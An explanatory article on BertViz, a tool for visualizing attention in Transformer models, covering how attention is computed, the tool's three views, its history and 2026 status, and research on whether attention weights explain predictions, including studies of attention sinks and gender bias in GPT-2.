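# BertViz: Jesse Vig's tool for visualizing attention in Transformer models

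## What BertViz draws and how it was built

BertViz is an open-source Python library that draws the attention weights of Transformer language models, which include BERT, GPT-2 and most later large language models. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one token (a word or a piece of a word) contributes when a layer of the model updates another token's representation. BertViz displays these weights as interactive pictures in a Jupyter or Colab notebook, a browser document for writing and running Python. Jesse Vig started the project in December 2018. The standard description is Vig (2019), *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, a demonstration paper from the Palo Alto Research Center in California.

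BertViz has three views. The head view lists the input tokens in two columns and connects them with lines, which are heavier for larger attention weights. The user picks a layer and which of its attention heads to show. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head in the model, arranged in a grid with one row per layer. The neuron view shows the numbers used to compute the attention weights for a single token in a single head.

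### How a Transformer layer computes attention

BERT, which Google published in 2018, splits "strawberries" into two tokens, "straw" and "berries". It also adds a marker token at the start of the input and a separator token after each sentence. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers that combines what the model has learned about that token with information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Attention is the step in each layer that passes information between tokens. The rest of the layer processes each token separately.

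An attention head is one such computation, with its own learned parameters. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. In *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, Vig (2019) explains that the query belongs to the attending token and the key to the attended token, and that together they determine the weight. The value vector is the content that moves from the attended token to the attending token.

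To find the weights for token *i*, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token: it multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length and applies a function known as softmax. Written out for a single pair of tokens, the 2019 paper's formula is:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

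Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that token *i* draws from token *j*, $d$ is the number of components in a query or key vector, and $N$ is the number of tokens on which token *i* may draw. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights come out positive and sum to one. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

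The result, $z_i$, feeds into the update of token *i*.

Suppose a query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of three tokens. In BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, the vectors have 64 components, so the head divides by 8 and gets 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first token would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, and a softmax over large numbers puts nearly all the weight on a single token, which makes a model hard to train.

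For BERT, $N$ is the length of the whole input, while for GPT-2 it is *i*, the token's own position. They differ because the models learn different tasks. BERT's main training task is to predict a missing word from the context on both sides of it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learns to predict the next token and generates text the same way. If its fifth token could attend to the sixth during training, the input would already contain the answer, and when the model is generating text, the sixth token does not exist yet.

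Software enforces this restriction with a mask on the scores. Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends* describes adding minus infinity to the score of every later token before the softmax, which makes that token's weight zero. The page also shows how to remove the mask from a model like GPT-2 so that it can serve as a text encoder, which means that the direction of attention is a setting separate from the attention formula. In the head view, with the tokens listed from top to bottom, GPT-2's lines run level or upward, while BERT's also run downward.

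### Too many patterns to look at

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. The heads share no parameters, so each can distribute attention in its own way. BERT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, which produce 144 attention patterns for every input. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, which produce 384. Vig set out to address the difficulty of examining so many patterns.

Even a short text produces many attention weights. One of Vig's standard examples, the sentence pair "I went to the store" and "At the store, I bought fresh strawberries", comes to 19 tokens, including the markers BERT adds. Each head produces a 19-by-19 table of weights, so BERT-Large would produce 138,624 weights for the pair. Researchers had visualized attention for years, using heatmaps of a single table or lines between two columns of words. Those methods suited earlier networks with a single layer of attention,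 but they didn't let researchers survey hundreds of heads at once or see why a particular head behaved as it did.

### From Jones's visualizer to BertViz

Llion Jones, a co-author of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, had already written a visualizer for models with many attention heads. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, traces it to a technical-report version of the 2017 paper and to Tensor2Tensor, the Google code library that included it. Jones's tool drew the heads of one layer on top of one another, in different colors.

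But Jones had written the tool for encoder-decoder models. The original Transformer was one such model, built for translation. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation using the encoder's output. BERT keeps only the encoder, and GPT-2 keeps only the decoder. Vig writes in *Deconstructing BERT* that when BERT appeared, he could find no tool that showed its attention patterns, so he modified Jones's to work with a version of BERT in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework.

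The BertViz code repository dates from 16 December 2018, according to the *BertViz* listing on Ecosyste.ms. Blog posts introduced the tool to a wider public in the following months. The first used what is now the head view to describe six recurring patterns in BERT. The second, which KDnuggets reposted in March 2019, added an "attention details view" that opened with a click and showed the query and key vectors. Vig presented this view, which became the neuron view, as a way to see how BERT forms the patterns that the original tool displayed. A third post, *OpenAI GPT-2: Understanding Language Generation through Visualization* (Vig, 2019), is dated 23 April 2019 on the site TOPBOTS.

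Vig presented all three views in a preprint in April 2019, using their current names except for the head view, which he called the "attention-head view". A paper with BertViz in its title appeared at a workshop on debugging machine-learning models at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In July, Vig presented the final version in the system demonstrations track at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Florence. Papers in that track present working software, and this one supports its claims with worked examples rather than experiments.

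In the April preprint, Vig wrote that attention can help interpret a model's decisions. He was more careful in the July ACL version, where he wrote only of interpreting the model and added that attention may have limited value in explaining individual predictions. He cited *Attention Is Not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, which the preprint had mentioned only under future work.

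Vig credits Jones in both versions. The head view closely follows the Tensor2Tensor original, including its colored lines, but Vig adapted it to encoder-only and decoder-only models. He also added the model view and the neuron view. He hoped to join the three views in a single interface, let users alter the model from within the tool, and display the value vectors. The current documentation still describes three separate views, none of which shows value vectors. A heavy line in BertViz therefore shows that one token's value vector has a large weight in the average computed for another token, but not what that vector contains or how large it is.

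### The library in 2026

BertViz's head and model views require only the attention weights and the tokens as strings. According to the *BertViz* page on PyPI, the Python package index, the user loads a model through Hugging Face's Transformers library with `output_attentions=True`, runs a text through it, takes the weights from the output, and calls `head_view(attention, tokens)` or `model_view(attention, tokens)`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the weights come as one array per layer. Each array holds a square table for every head, and each row of the table lists one token's attention weights over all the tokens in the text.

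Because these two views only draw arrays, they do not depend on the details of any one model. An older README on GitHub lists four supported models: BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and RoBERTa. According to the current one, BertViz supports most Hugging Face models and any other standard Transformer whose weights the user can supply in the same format.

BertViz also supports encoder-decoder models, the kind Jones had in mind. The user passes in the attention weights within the encoder, those within the decoder, and the cross-attention weights from the decoder to the encoder, then switches between the three sets with a menu. In the documentation's example, an English-to-German translation model is given the sentence "She sees the small elephant", and the cross-attention display links the German tokens to the English ones. For models such as BERT that accept a pair of sentences, the user can specify where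 the second sentence begins and then filter the lines by sentence with a menu. All three views can also return their output as HTML, which the user can save as an interactive figure and open in a browser without Python.

Development has slowed since the early years. piwheels' *bertviz* page lists five releases from version 1.0.0 in February 2021 to 1.4.0 in April 2022. The latest version, 1.4.1, was probably released on 1 June 2025, the date DepScope's *bertviz* page gives for the last update. Gitpedia's *Bertviz* page still showed it as the newest version a year later.

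Unlike the other views, the neuron view works only with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and only with the modified copies of them that come with BertViz. It displays the query and key vectors, which Hugging Face's standard interface does not return, so someone has to edit a model's code to expose them. BertViz can't work the vectors out from the attention weights, because many different queries and keys produce the same weights. For example, applying the same rotation to every query and key in a head changes their components but leaves all the dot products the same.

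The other two views draw the full table of attention weights, but Transformer software has moved to faster methods that save time and memory by not writing out that table. Hugging Face's default is now SDPA, PyTorch's built-in implementation of scaled dot-product attention. The fast methods carry out the same mathematics. FlashAttention-2, for instance, works through the table in small blocks in the processor's fast on-chip memory.

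Hugging Face's documentation is not entirely consistent about when the attention weights are available. The page on model outputs, for version 5.10 of the library, lists them as available when the user sets `output_attentions=True`. The page on attention backends, for version 5.12, requires an attention function to return its result but treats the weights as optional. An older change to the documentation, *Add support for sdpa*, explicitly warns that SDPA does not support `output_attentions=True` and that the library will fall back on the slower "eager" implementation, which does build the table of weights. In a GitHub report about a text-to-speech program, a developer describes getting an error with no fallback.

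The safe course is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, which BertViz's sample code does not do. The sample code also takes the last item in the model's output as the attention weights. Hugging Face drops missing items from that output, so if a backend omitted the weights without raising an error, the code would pass BertViz some other array. Using `outputs.attentions` avoids this. Such mismatches may well become more common because Transformers keeps changing. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 on 29 October 2026.

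## Evidence from single sentences: the head, model and neuron views

In the posts and papers that introduced BertViz, Vig used short texts he chose himself, often a single sentence. He reported patterns he saw in the lines and colors, but did not count how often they occurred in a larger body of text.

### The head view

The head view puts the attending tokens on the left and the attended tokens on the right. Each head in the chosen layer has its own color, and the user turns heads on or off by clicking a row of colored squares. A single head can have 361 lines for the 19-token "strawberries" example, so filters help make the view readable. Selecting a token on the left hides every line that starts elsewhere and shades the tokens on the right by weight. The sentence filter can also show lines in only one direction, such as from the first sentence to the second.

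Vig used this view to find his six patterns in BERT-Base. His examples come from the sentence pair "I went to the store" and "At the store, I bought fresh strawberries".

| Attention goes mostly to | Example |
|---|---|
| The next token | "I" attends almost entirely to "went" |
| The previous token | "went" attends mostly to "I" |
| Identical or related tokens | The first "store" attends mostly to itself and the second "store" |
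| Identical or related tokens in the other sentence | The second "store" attends mostly to the first |
| Other tokens that help predict this one | "straw" and "berries" attend mostly to each other |
| Marker tokens | "store" attends mostly to the two separators |

Some of these patterns are much clearer than others. The next-token example comes from layer 2, head 0 (the first head of the third layer, since BertViz counts from zero). Its pattern holds except around the separator, which attends mostly to the marker at the start of the input. By contrast, the head that links the two "stores" also spreads attention over many other words.

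The "strawberries" example has more than one plausible explanation. Each half of the word helps predict the other, as Vig proposed, but the halves are also adjacent and belong to the same word. A head that tracked either of those relations would produce the same lines. To tell these explanations apart, a user would need a sentence in which the predictive word is several tokens away from the word it predicts.

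Vig also thought that links between matching words in two sentences might help BERT with its second training task, which is to judge whether one sentence follows another. He suggested that attention to the separators might pass information about a whole sentence to its individual tokens. He did not test either idea.

In GPT-2, Vig found heads that picked out list items, verbs and acronyms. He wrote that these heads behaved similarly on other inputs, but gave no figures. Other heads seemed to respond to names, subject-verb pairs, and matching quotation marks or brackets.

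Vig's main example for the head view concerns gender bias. He gave the smallest version of GPT-2 the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same prompt ending in "He". The model generated the most probable token at each step. The continuation after "She" was "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about'", which implies that the nurse is speaking. After "He", it was "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which implies that "He" is the doctor. In a head that seemed to connect pronouns with the people they refer to, Vig found that "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

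The comparison is fairly clean because each token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so "doctor" and "nurse" each have the same key vector in both prompts. Any change in how the head divides attention between them must come from the pronoun's query vector.

But the example doesn't show that this head affected the continuation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the others also pass information to the pronoun. One pair of occupations also can't show how general the bias is. In the April preprint, Vig suggested finding the components that encode gender in this head and changing them to control the bias. That would be an intervention, a method researchers later used to study gender bias in GPT-2.

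### The model view

A user who doesn't know which head to look at can start with the model view. Its thumbnails are small, unlabeled versions of the head view, and clicking one enlarges it and shows the tokens. The display can be slow for long texts or large models, so the documentation on PyPI recommends limiting it to certain layers. The user can also limit it to certain heads. Vig's figure for BERT in the ACL paper covers four layers and six heads per layer, or 24 of the model's 144 heads.

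The thumbnails are too small to read word by word, but their shapes can be informative. A head in which every token attends to itself produces a stack of level lines. If the lines all slope by one step, the tokens are attending to their neighbors. Vig gave GPT-2 the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy" and saw the first shape in layer 0, head 1 and the second in layer 2, head 2. Many other heads sent all their attention to the first token. He interpreted this as null attention, a default for when the text lacks whatever the head responds to.

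Vig proposed using the model view to study paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. Someone studying this task would want to know which words the model matches across the texts. Both columns show one sentence above the other, so a head's attention within each sentence appears as two separate blocks of lines. Attention between the sentences appears as a cross-hatch, with lines running from the top left to the bottom right and from the bottom left to the top right. Vig's example was layer 3, head 0 of BERT-Base, for the sentences "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". The user can open that head in the head view to see which words it connects.

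This is a quick way to cut 144 heads down to a few candidates. It does not show that those heads detect paraphrases, and the BERT model in Vig's example had only its general training, with none in paraphrase detection. His sentences also make several explanations hard to tell apart, because they share four of their six words and the matching words are in the same order, always seven tokens apart once BERT has added its markers. A head could produce the cross-hatch by matching meanings, by matching identical words, or by attending to the token a fixed distance away. Sentences that express the same idea in different words and a different order would make a better test.

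### The neuron view

In the neuron view, the user picks a layer, a head and an attending token, and BertViz lays out the calculation of the attention weights from left to right in five columns:

1. **Query q:** the query vector of the selected token.
2. **Key k:** the key vector of each token that it can attend to.
3. **q × k:** the products of the matching components of the query and each key.
4. **q · k:** their sum, the dot product.
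5. **Softmax:** the attention weights.

Vig calls the components of the query and key vectors "neurons". BertViz draws each vector as a strip of colored bands, one per component. Blue means positive, orange means negative, and a stronger color means a larger magnitude. A third column shows how much each component adds to or subtracts from a score.

To see how the columns fit together, suppose the selected token's query is (2, 0, 1, −1) and the token can attend to three tokens, A, B and C. Because the query has four components, the head divides each dot product by 2, the square root of 4.

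| Token | Key | q × k | q · k | Divided by 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.12 |
| B | (2, 0, 1, −1) | (4, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.87 |
| C | (−1, 3, 1, 1) | (−2, 0, 1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 0.02 |

Token B gets most of the attention. The first component matters most, contributing 4 to B's score, 2 to A's and −2 to C's. Token C's second component is large, at 3, but adds nothing to its score because the query's second component is zero.

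### Vig's readings of the neuron view

Vig used the neuron view to examine layer 1, head 10 of GPT-2 small, again with the "quick, brown fox" text. With the last token selected, the view showed that its attention weights fell gradually with distance. He had not mentioned this decline when he used the head view, where he described the same head as spreading attention roughly evenly over the earlier words.

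Vig concluded that the weights depended little on what the text said, because the query vectors were nearly the same for every token except the first. He also concluded that a few components produced most of the decline in attention, since their products with the query fell as the distance between tokens grew. He suggested that changing those components could lengthen or shorten the head's reach. A longer reach might suit a scientific text, for example, and a shorter one a children's story.

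The evidence doesn't fully support the first conclusion. If the queries are nearly identical, it makes little difference which token is attending. But the scores also depend on the keys, which the content of the attended tokens could still affect. A test would be to run other texts of the same length, or the same words in a different order, and check whether the curve stays the same.

Vig had already examined three heads of BERT-Base in his second blog post. In layer 0, head 0, each token spreads its attention fairly evenly over its own sentence and largely ignores the other one. Two to four components dominate the scores, and their products are positive when the two tokens are in the same sentence and strongly negative when they are not. Vig traced this to BERT's input, where the model adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and a different one to every token of the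 second, so even the first layer can tell the two sentences apart.

A few components are enough to concentrate attention within a sentence because softmax magnifies differences between scores. Suppose a component has the value 3 for tokens of the first sentence and −3 for tokens of the second, in both queries and keys. It then adds 9 to the dot product of two tokens in the same sentence and subtracts 9 when they are in different sentences. After division by 8, the gap is 2.25, so a token in the same sentence gets about 9.5 times as much attention as an otherwise equal token in the other. With two such components, the ratio is about 90.

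Layer 7, head 3 sends most of its attention to the separators, and again a small, fixed set of components accounted for most of its scores. In the next-token head, layer 2, head 0, many components contributed, and which ones were active changed with the token's position. Vig's explanation was that BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, and each position's query has to match the key of one particular neighbor out of all of them, which would be difficult with only a few components.

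### What a single component means

Vig's readings rely on the third column, which shows the products of individual components. But those products can change a great deal while the attention weights stay exactly the same.

One way to change them is to add the same vector to every key. Adding (1, 1, 1, 1) to the three keys in the example raises each dot product by 2, because the query's components sum to 2. The scaled scores go from 1, 3 and −1 to 2, 4 and 0. Softmax ignores a constant *c* added to every score $s_j$, since it cancels:

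$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_m + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_j}}{e^{c} \sum_m e^{s_m}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa all add such a vector, a learned bias, to every key in a head. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that it has no effect on the output, then checked this by replacing all the key biases in a trained RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another stayed at 0.9060. When they did the same to the query biases, accuracy fell to 0.4101, because a change to the query affects each token's score differently. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also finds the key bias irrelevant, and treats the underlying property of softmax as well known. The later visualization tool AttentionViz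 (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to shift all keys by the same vector, which moves them closer to the queries in its plots without changing attention.

The products also change under a change of basis, which replaces the components with mixtures of the old ones. The head can multiply every query by the transpose of an invertible matrix *M* and every key by the inverse of *M*, and the two cancel in the dot product:

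$$(M^{\top} q) \cdot (M^{-1} k) = q^{\top} M M^{-1} k = q \cdot k$$

Rotating the queries and keys together is a special case. One such rotation of the four-component example makes each new component half of a sum or difference of the old ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1{+}x_2{+}x_3{+}x_4,\;\; x_1{-}x_2{+}x_3{-}x_4,\;\; x_1{+}x_2{-}x_3{-}x_4,\;\; x_1{-}x_2{-}x_3{+}x_4)$$

It turns the query into (1, 2, 1, 0) and the keys into (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1, 0) and (2, −2, 0, −2). The dot products are still 2, 6 and −2. The next table shows the third column of the neuron view for all three versions of the head.

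| Token | Original q × k | After adding (1, 1, 1, 1) to the keys | After the rotation | Weight in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.12 |
| B | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (6, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 4, 1, 0) | 0.87 |
| C | (−2, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 2, −2) | (2, −4, 0, 0) | 0.02 |

In the original, the first component separates B from C and the second contributes nothing. After the rotation, the second component provides nearly all of the separation. A user comparing the two versions in BertViz would attribute the same attention pattern to different "neurons".

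Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in an appendix passage headed "Activation Properties". They distinguish vectors that have a "privileged basis", where the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with single components, from vectors that don't. A layer's ordinary neurons have one because the model applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. Queries, keys and values don't, and the researchers conclude that it "doesn't really make sense" to look at their individual components. They also write the attention formula without queries or keys, by multiplying the two matrices that produce them into one. The attention weights do have a privileged basis, since each one belongs to a particular pair of tokens, so the objection applies to the neuron view but not to the head and model views.

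The neuron view is still accurate, because it shows the numbers that this particular trained model multiplies and adds, and changing one of them can change the model's attention. But what these numbers mean doesn't carry over to another head, or to an equivalent version of the same head.

Some of Vig's observations are also more robust than others. Adding a vector to every key moves all the entries for a component up or down by the same amount, so the differences between rows stay the same. In the example, B's first entry exceeds A's by 2 both before and after. The contrast between the two sentences in BERT's layer 0, head 0 is such a difference and would remain, although the signs of the products might change. A change of basis could spread that contrast over all 64 components. The finding that two to four of them dominate therefore describes BERT's trained parameters and cannot be worked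 out from the attention weights.

### From a picture to a hypothesis

Vig called some of the six patterns "somewhat subjective" and asked readers to treat his interpretations as preliminary. He compared data visualizations to Rorschach tests, in which people say what they see in inkblots, because "our interpretations may be colored by our own beliefs and expectations".

The number of heads adds to the problem, because a user looking through 144 patterns is likely to find one that fits almost any idea about a sentence, and may have chosen the sentence to illustrate that idea. A picture can still refute a claim, such as that a head always attends to the previous token, by showing one clear counterexample. Supporting a general claim requires testing it on new texts, preferably ones for which competing explanations predict different attention.

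A more recent case shows how much a description based on narrow examples can miss. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also connected the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". The examples of years suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986, but not for later years.

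## What corpus measurements and interventions found

Vig soon followed his single-sentence examples with counts over a large body of text. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) sampled 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which was not in GPT-2's training data. They ran GPT-2 small on these sentences and based their measurements on 10,000 of them. They used the spaCy software library to identify each word's part of speech and the grammatical links between words.

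The counts support the idea that heads specialize. For 13 of the 16 part-of-speech labels, at least one head gives words with that label more than twice their average share of attention. Nouns, for example, get 43% of the attention from head 0 in layer 9, compared with 21% across all heads. The five heads that attend most to determiners such as "the" are all in the first four layers, while the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three.

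### When a pattern looks like grammar

Vig and Belinkov also asked whether attention follows dependencies, the grammatical links between pairs of words such as a verb and its subject. Their measure, dependency alignment, is the share of a head's attention that runs between words with such a link:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,\text{dep}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

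The sums run over every pair of tokens in every sentence *x*, and dep is 1 if the pair has a dependency and 0 otherwise. Alignment peaked in layers 2 to 4, which the researchers call the middle layers, of a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 11.

Layer 4, head 11 had the highest alignment, 0.42, but it simply attends to the previous token. In the Wikipedia sentences, neighboring tokens have a 42% chance of sharing a dependency, so a rule that always picked the previous token would get the same score without using any grammar. A second measure, of how much the attention between two positions varies from sentence to sentence, confirmed that the head ignores content. On a scale from 0 to 1, the head scored 0.004, the lowest in the model.

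In BertViz, a user could easily mistake a head that attends to the previous token for one that tracks grammar. On Vig's text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", the previous-token head would connect "fox" to "brown", "jumps" to "fox" and "over" to "jumps", which are all real dependencies. It would also connect "brown" to the comma and "the" to "over", which are not, but a user looking for grammar might overlook those lines.

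The result for whole layers may also partly reflect distance, since layers 2 to 4 could align with grammar because they attend to nearby words. The chance of a dependency falls from 0.42 for neighboring tokens to 0.07 at a distance of five tokens and 0.02 at ten. Layers 2 to 4 have the shortest average attention distance, and across all heads, alignment falls as that distance grows (a correlation of −0.73). Vig and Belinkov compared each layer with the share of all token pairs that have a dependency, whatever their distance. Comparing it with pairs at the same distances would show whether the layers align with grammar more than distance alone explains.

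Vig and Belinkov ranked the sentences by each head's largest single attention weight to see what the head responded to most strongly. In layer 10, head 10, the top sentences contained acronyms, and the letters of an acronym attended to the part of the full name that would help predict the next letter. In layer 11, head 2, commas attended to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia". These lists are better evidence than a hand-picked sentence because they come from a search of the whole sample, but they show only a head's most extreme cases. Vig and Belinkov found that most heads responded to several kinds of pattern.

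### Null attention and attention sinks

All of these measurements exclude attention to the first token of the sentence, which received 57% of GPT-2's attention on average and more than 97% in some heads. Vig and Belinkov treated it as null attention, the default that Vig had seen in the model view. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the weights need a default target.

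The other figures exclude attention to the first token. In layer 9, head 0, 43% of the remaining attention goes to nouns. For a head that sends 97% of its attention to the first token, the scores describe only the other 3%.

Researchers now usually call such a token an attention sink, and newer models have them too. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured attention from one token to another a given number of places back, averaged over all layers and heads. In GPT-2, the average fell from 0.018 at a distance of 5 to 0.0017 at 95, then jumped to 0.0156 at 100, because under their sampling scheme the token 100 places back was at the start of the text. The jump was larger in two later models from Meta. Attention at a distance of 100 was 3.7 times the level at 5 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B.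 Dangal and Shakya dropped the distance of 100 from their analysis.

Heavy lines converging on the first token are therefore normal in BertViz views of GPT-style models, and are not evidence that the first word matters to the prediction. A user can set the weights on the first token to zero and rescale the others before plotting, which makes the rest of the pattern clearer but hides how small a part of the head's attention it represents.

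### The dispute over explanation

Counts like these show where attention goes, but not whether it determines what the model predicts. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two tests of whether attention weights are a faithful explanation, meaning that they reflect what produced the prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substituting very different weights should change the prediction.

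They ran both tests mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. These networks read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged the vectors, and the model made its prediction from the average.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input word. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means that the two measures rank the words identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. For negative sentences in a sentiment dataset, the correlation averaged 0.40, compared with 0.69 for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They suggested that this was because a recurrent network's vector for one word can contain information from all the others, so a large weight on "waste" need not mean that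 the word itself had a large influence. Transformers also mix information between tokens, so the same caution applies to the lines in BertViz from the second layer onward.

In the second test, they replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. For one negative movie review, the model had originally put most of its attention on "waste". The researchers found another set of weights that favored "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006. They found similar cases in every dataset, though less often where a few words determine the answer. For example, when a model had predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction.

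Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not make the first one wrong.

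They then checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On a task of sorting news articles into world and business, the score (F1, which has a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The news model hardly uses attention, so changing its attention is a poor test of whether attention explains its predictions. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

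Finally, they trained complete adversarial models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, although the attention patterns were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. To compare the original and adversarial weights, they gave each set to a simple network that processes each word separately. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the original weights held information about which words mattered. On a task about types of anemia, however, the adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones.

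Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's prediction depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. Attention can offer a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a reader, even when that explanation is not faithful. Their adversarial models reached the same predictions with different attention, which was a reason for caution about faithfulness.

### Why the task and the model matter

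In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) traced much of the disagreement to the choice of tasks. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, each word's attention score depends only on that word's vector and on fixed parameters, so the attention layer acts as a gate that scales each word up or down. When the task involves two texts, the scores for one text also depend on the other, and attention contributes more to the model's output.

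Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy on movie reviews by only 5.1 percentage points, from 90.7%. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell by 41 points from 75.7%, leaving it close to random guessing among three answers.

People also judged whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. They usually were with the original weights, but mostly were not after shuffling. With shuffled weights, the model still classified 84% of the movie reviews correctly, but it got only 24% right on a question-answering task.

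This study's tests of BERT and a Transformer for translation are the most relevant to BertViz. Shuffling these models' attention weights substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. Every weight in these models depends on a pair of tokens, so the gate analogy fails. Jain and Wallace's finding that shuffled attention often makes little difference therefore doesn't apply to the models BertViz displays. But because Vashishth and colleagues shuffled whole layers at a time, their results show that BERT depends on its attention weights, not that the heaviest line in one head explains a particular prediction.

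The debate continued, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) introduces it. BertViz's documentation on PyPI cites all three 2019 papers in a warning that displaying attention "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions". It recommends saliency methods to users who want to estimate how much each input token affects the output, and names two other tools that provide these methods, the Language Interpretability Toolkit and Ecco.

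An attention average can reveal little about a model's behavior. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. In the group where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures average over heads, so they could hide a single head that behaves differently in the two cases.

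### Testing attention heads for gender bias

Researchers can test whether a particular head affects the output by changing that head and leaving the rest of the model alone. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2, the subject of Vig's doctor and nurse example. Causal mediation analysis is a method from statistics that separates the routes by which a treatment has an effect. A drug might act on a disease directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In the GPT-2 study, changing the pronoun corresponds to changing the treatment, and an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

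One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, while "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. The researchers measured bias by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{was screaming})}{p(\text{was caring})}$$

They then changed "she" to "he" and defined three effects, each as a proportional change in *y*:

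- **Total effect:** the change in *y* when "he" replaces "she" and the whole model responds.
- **Direct effect:** the change when "he" replaces "she" but the head keeps the attention weights it had for "she".
- **Indirect effect:** the change when the text still has "she" but the head gets the weights it would have had for "he".

The indirect effect measures how much of the bias passes through the head's attention. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.50 and the four runs come out as follows:

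| Run | Pronoun in the text | Head's weights come from | Ratio *y* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | she | she | 0.50 | |
| Total | he | he | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.50 − 1 = 0.60 |
| Direct | he | she | 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.50 − 1 = 0.50 |
| Indirect | she | he | 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.50 − 1 = 0.10 |

In this invented case, a sixth of the total effect passes through the head. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total, which need not happen in a complex model. In GPT-2, their sum was close to the total.

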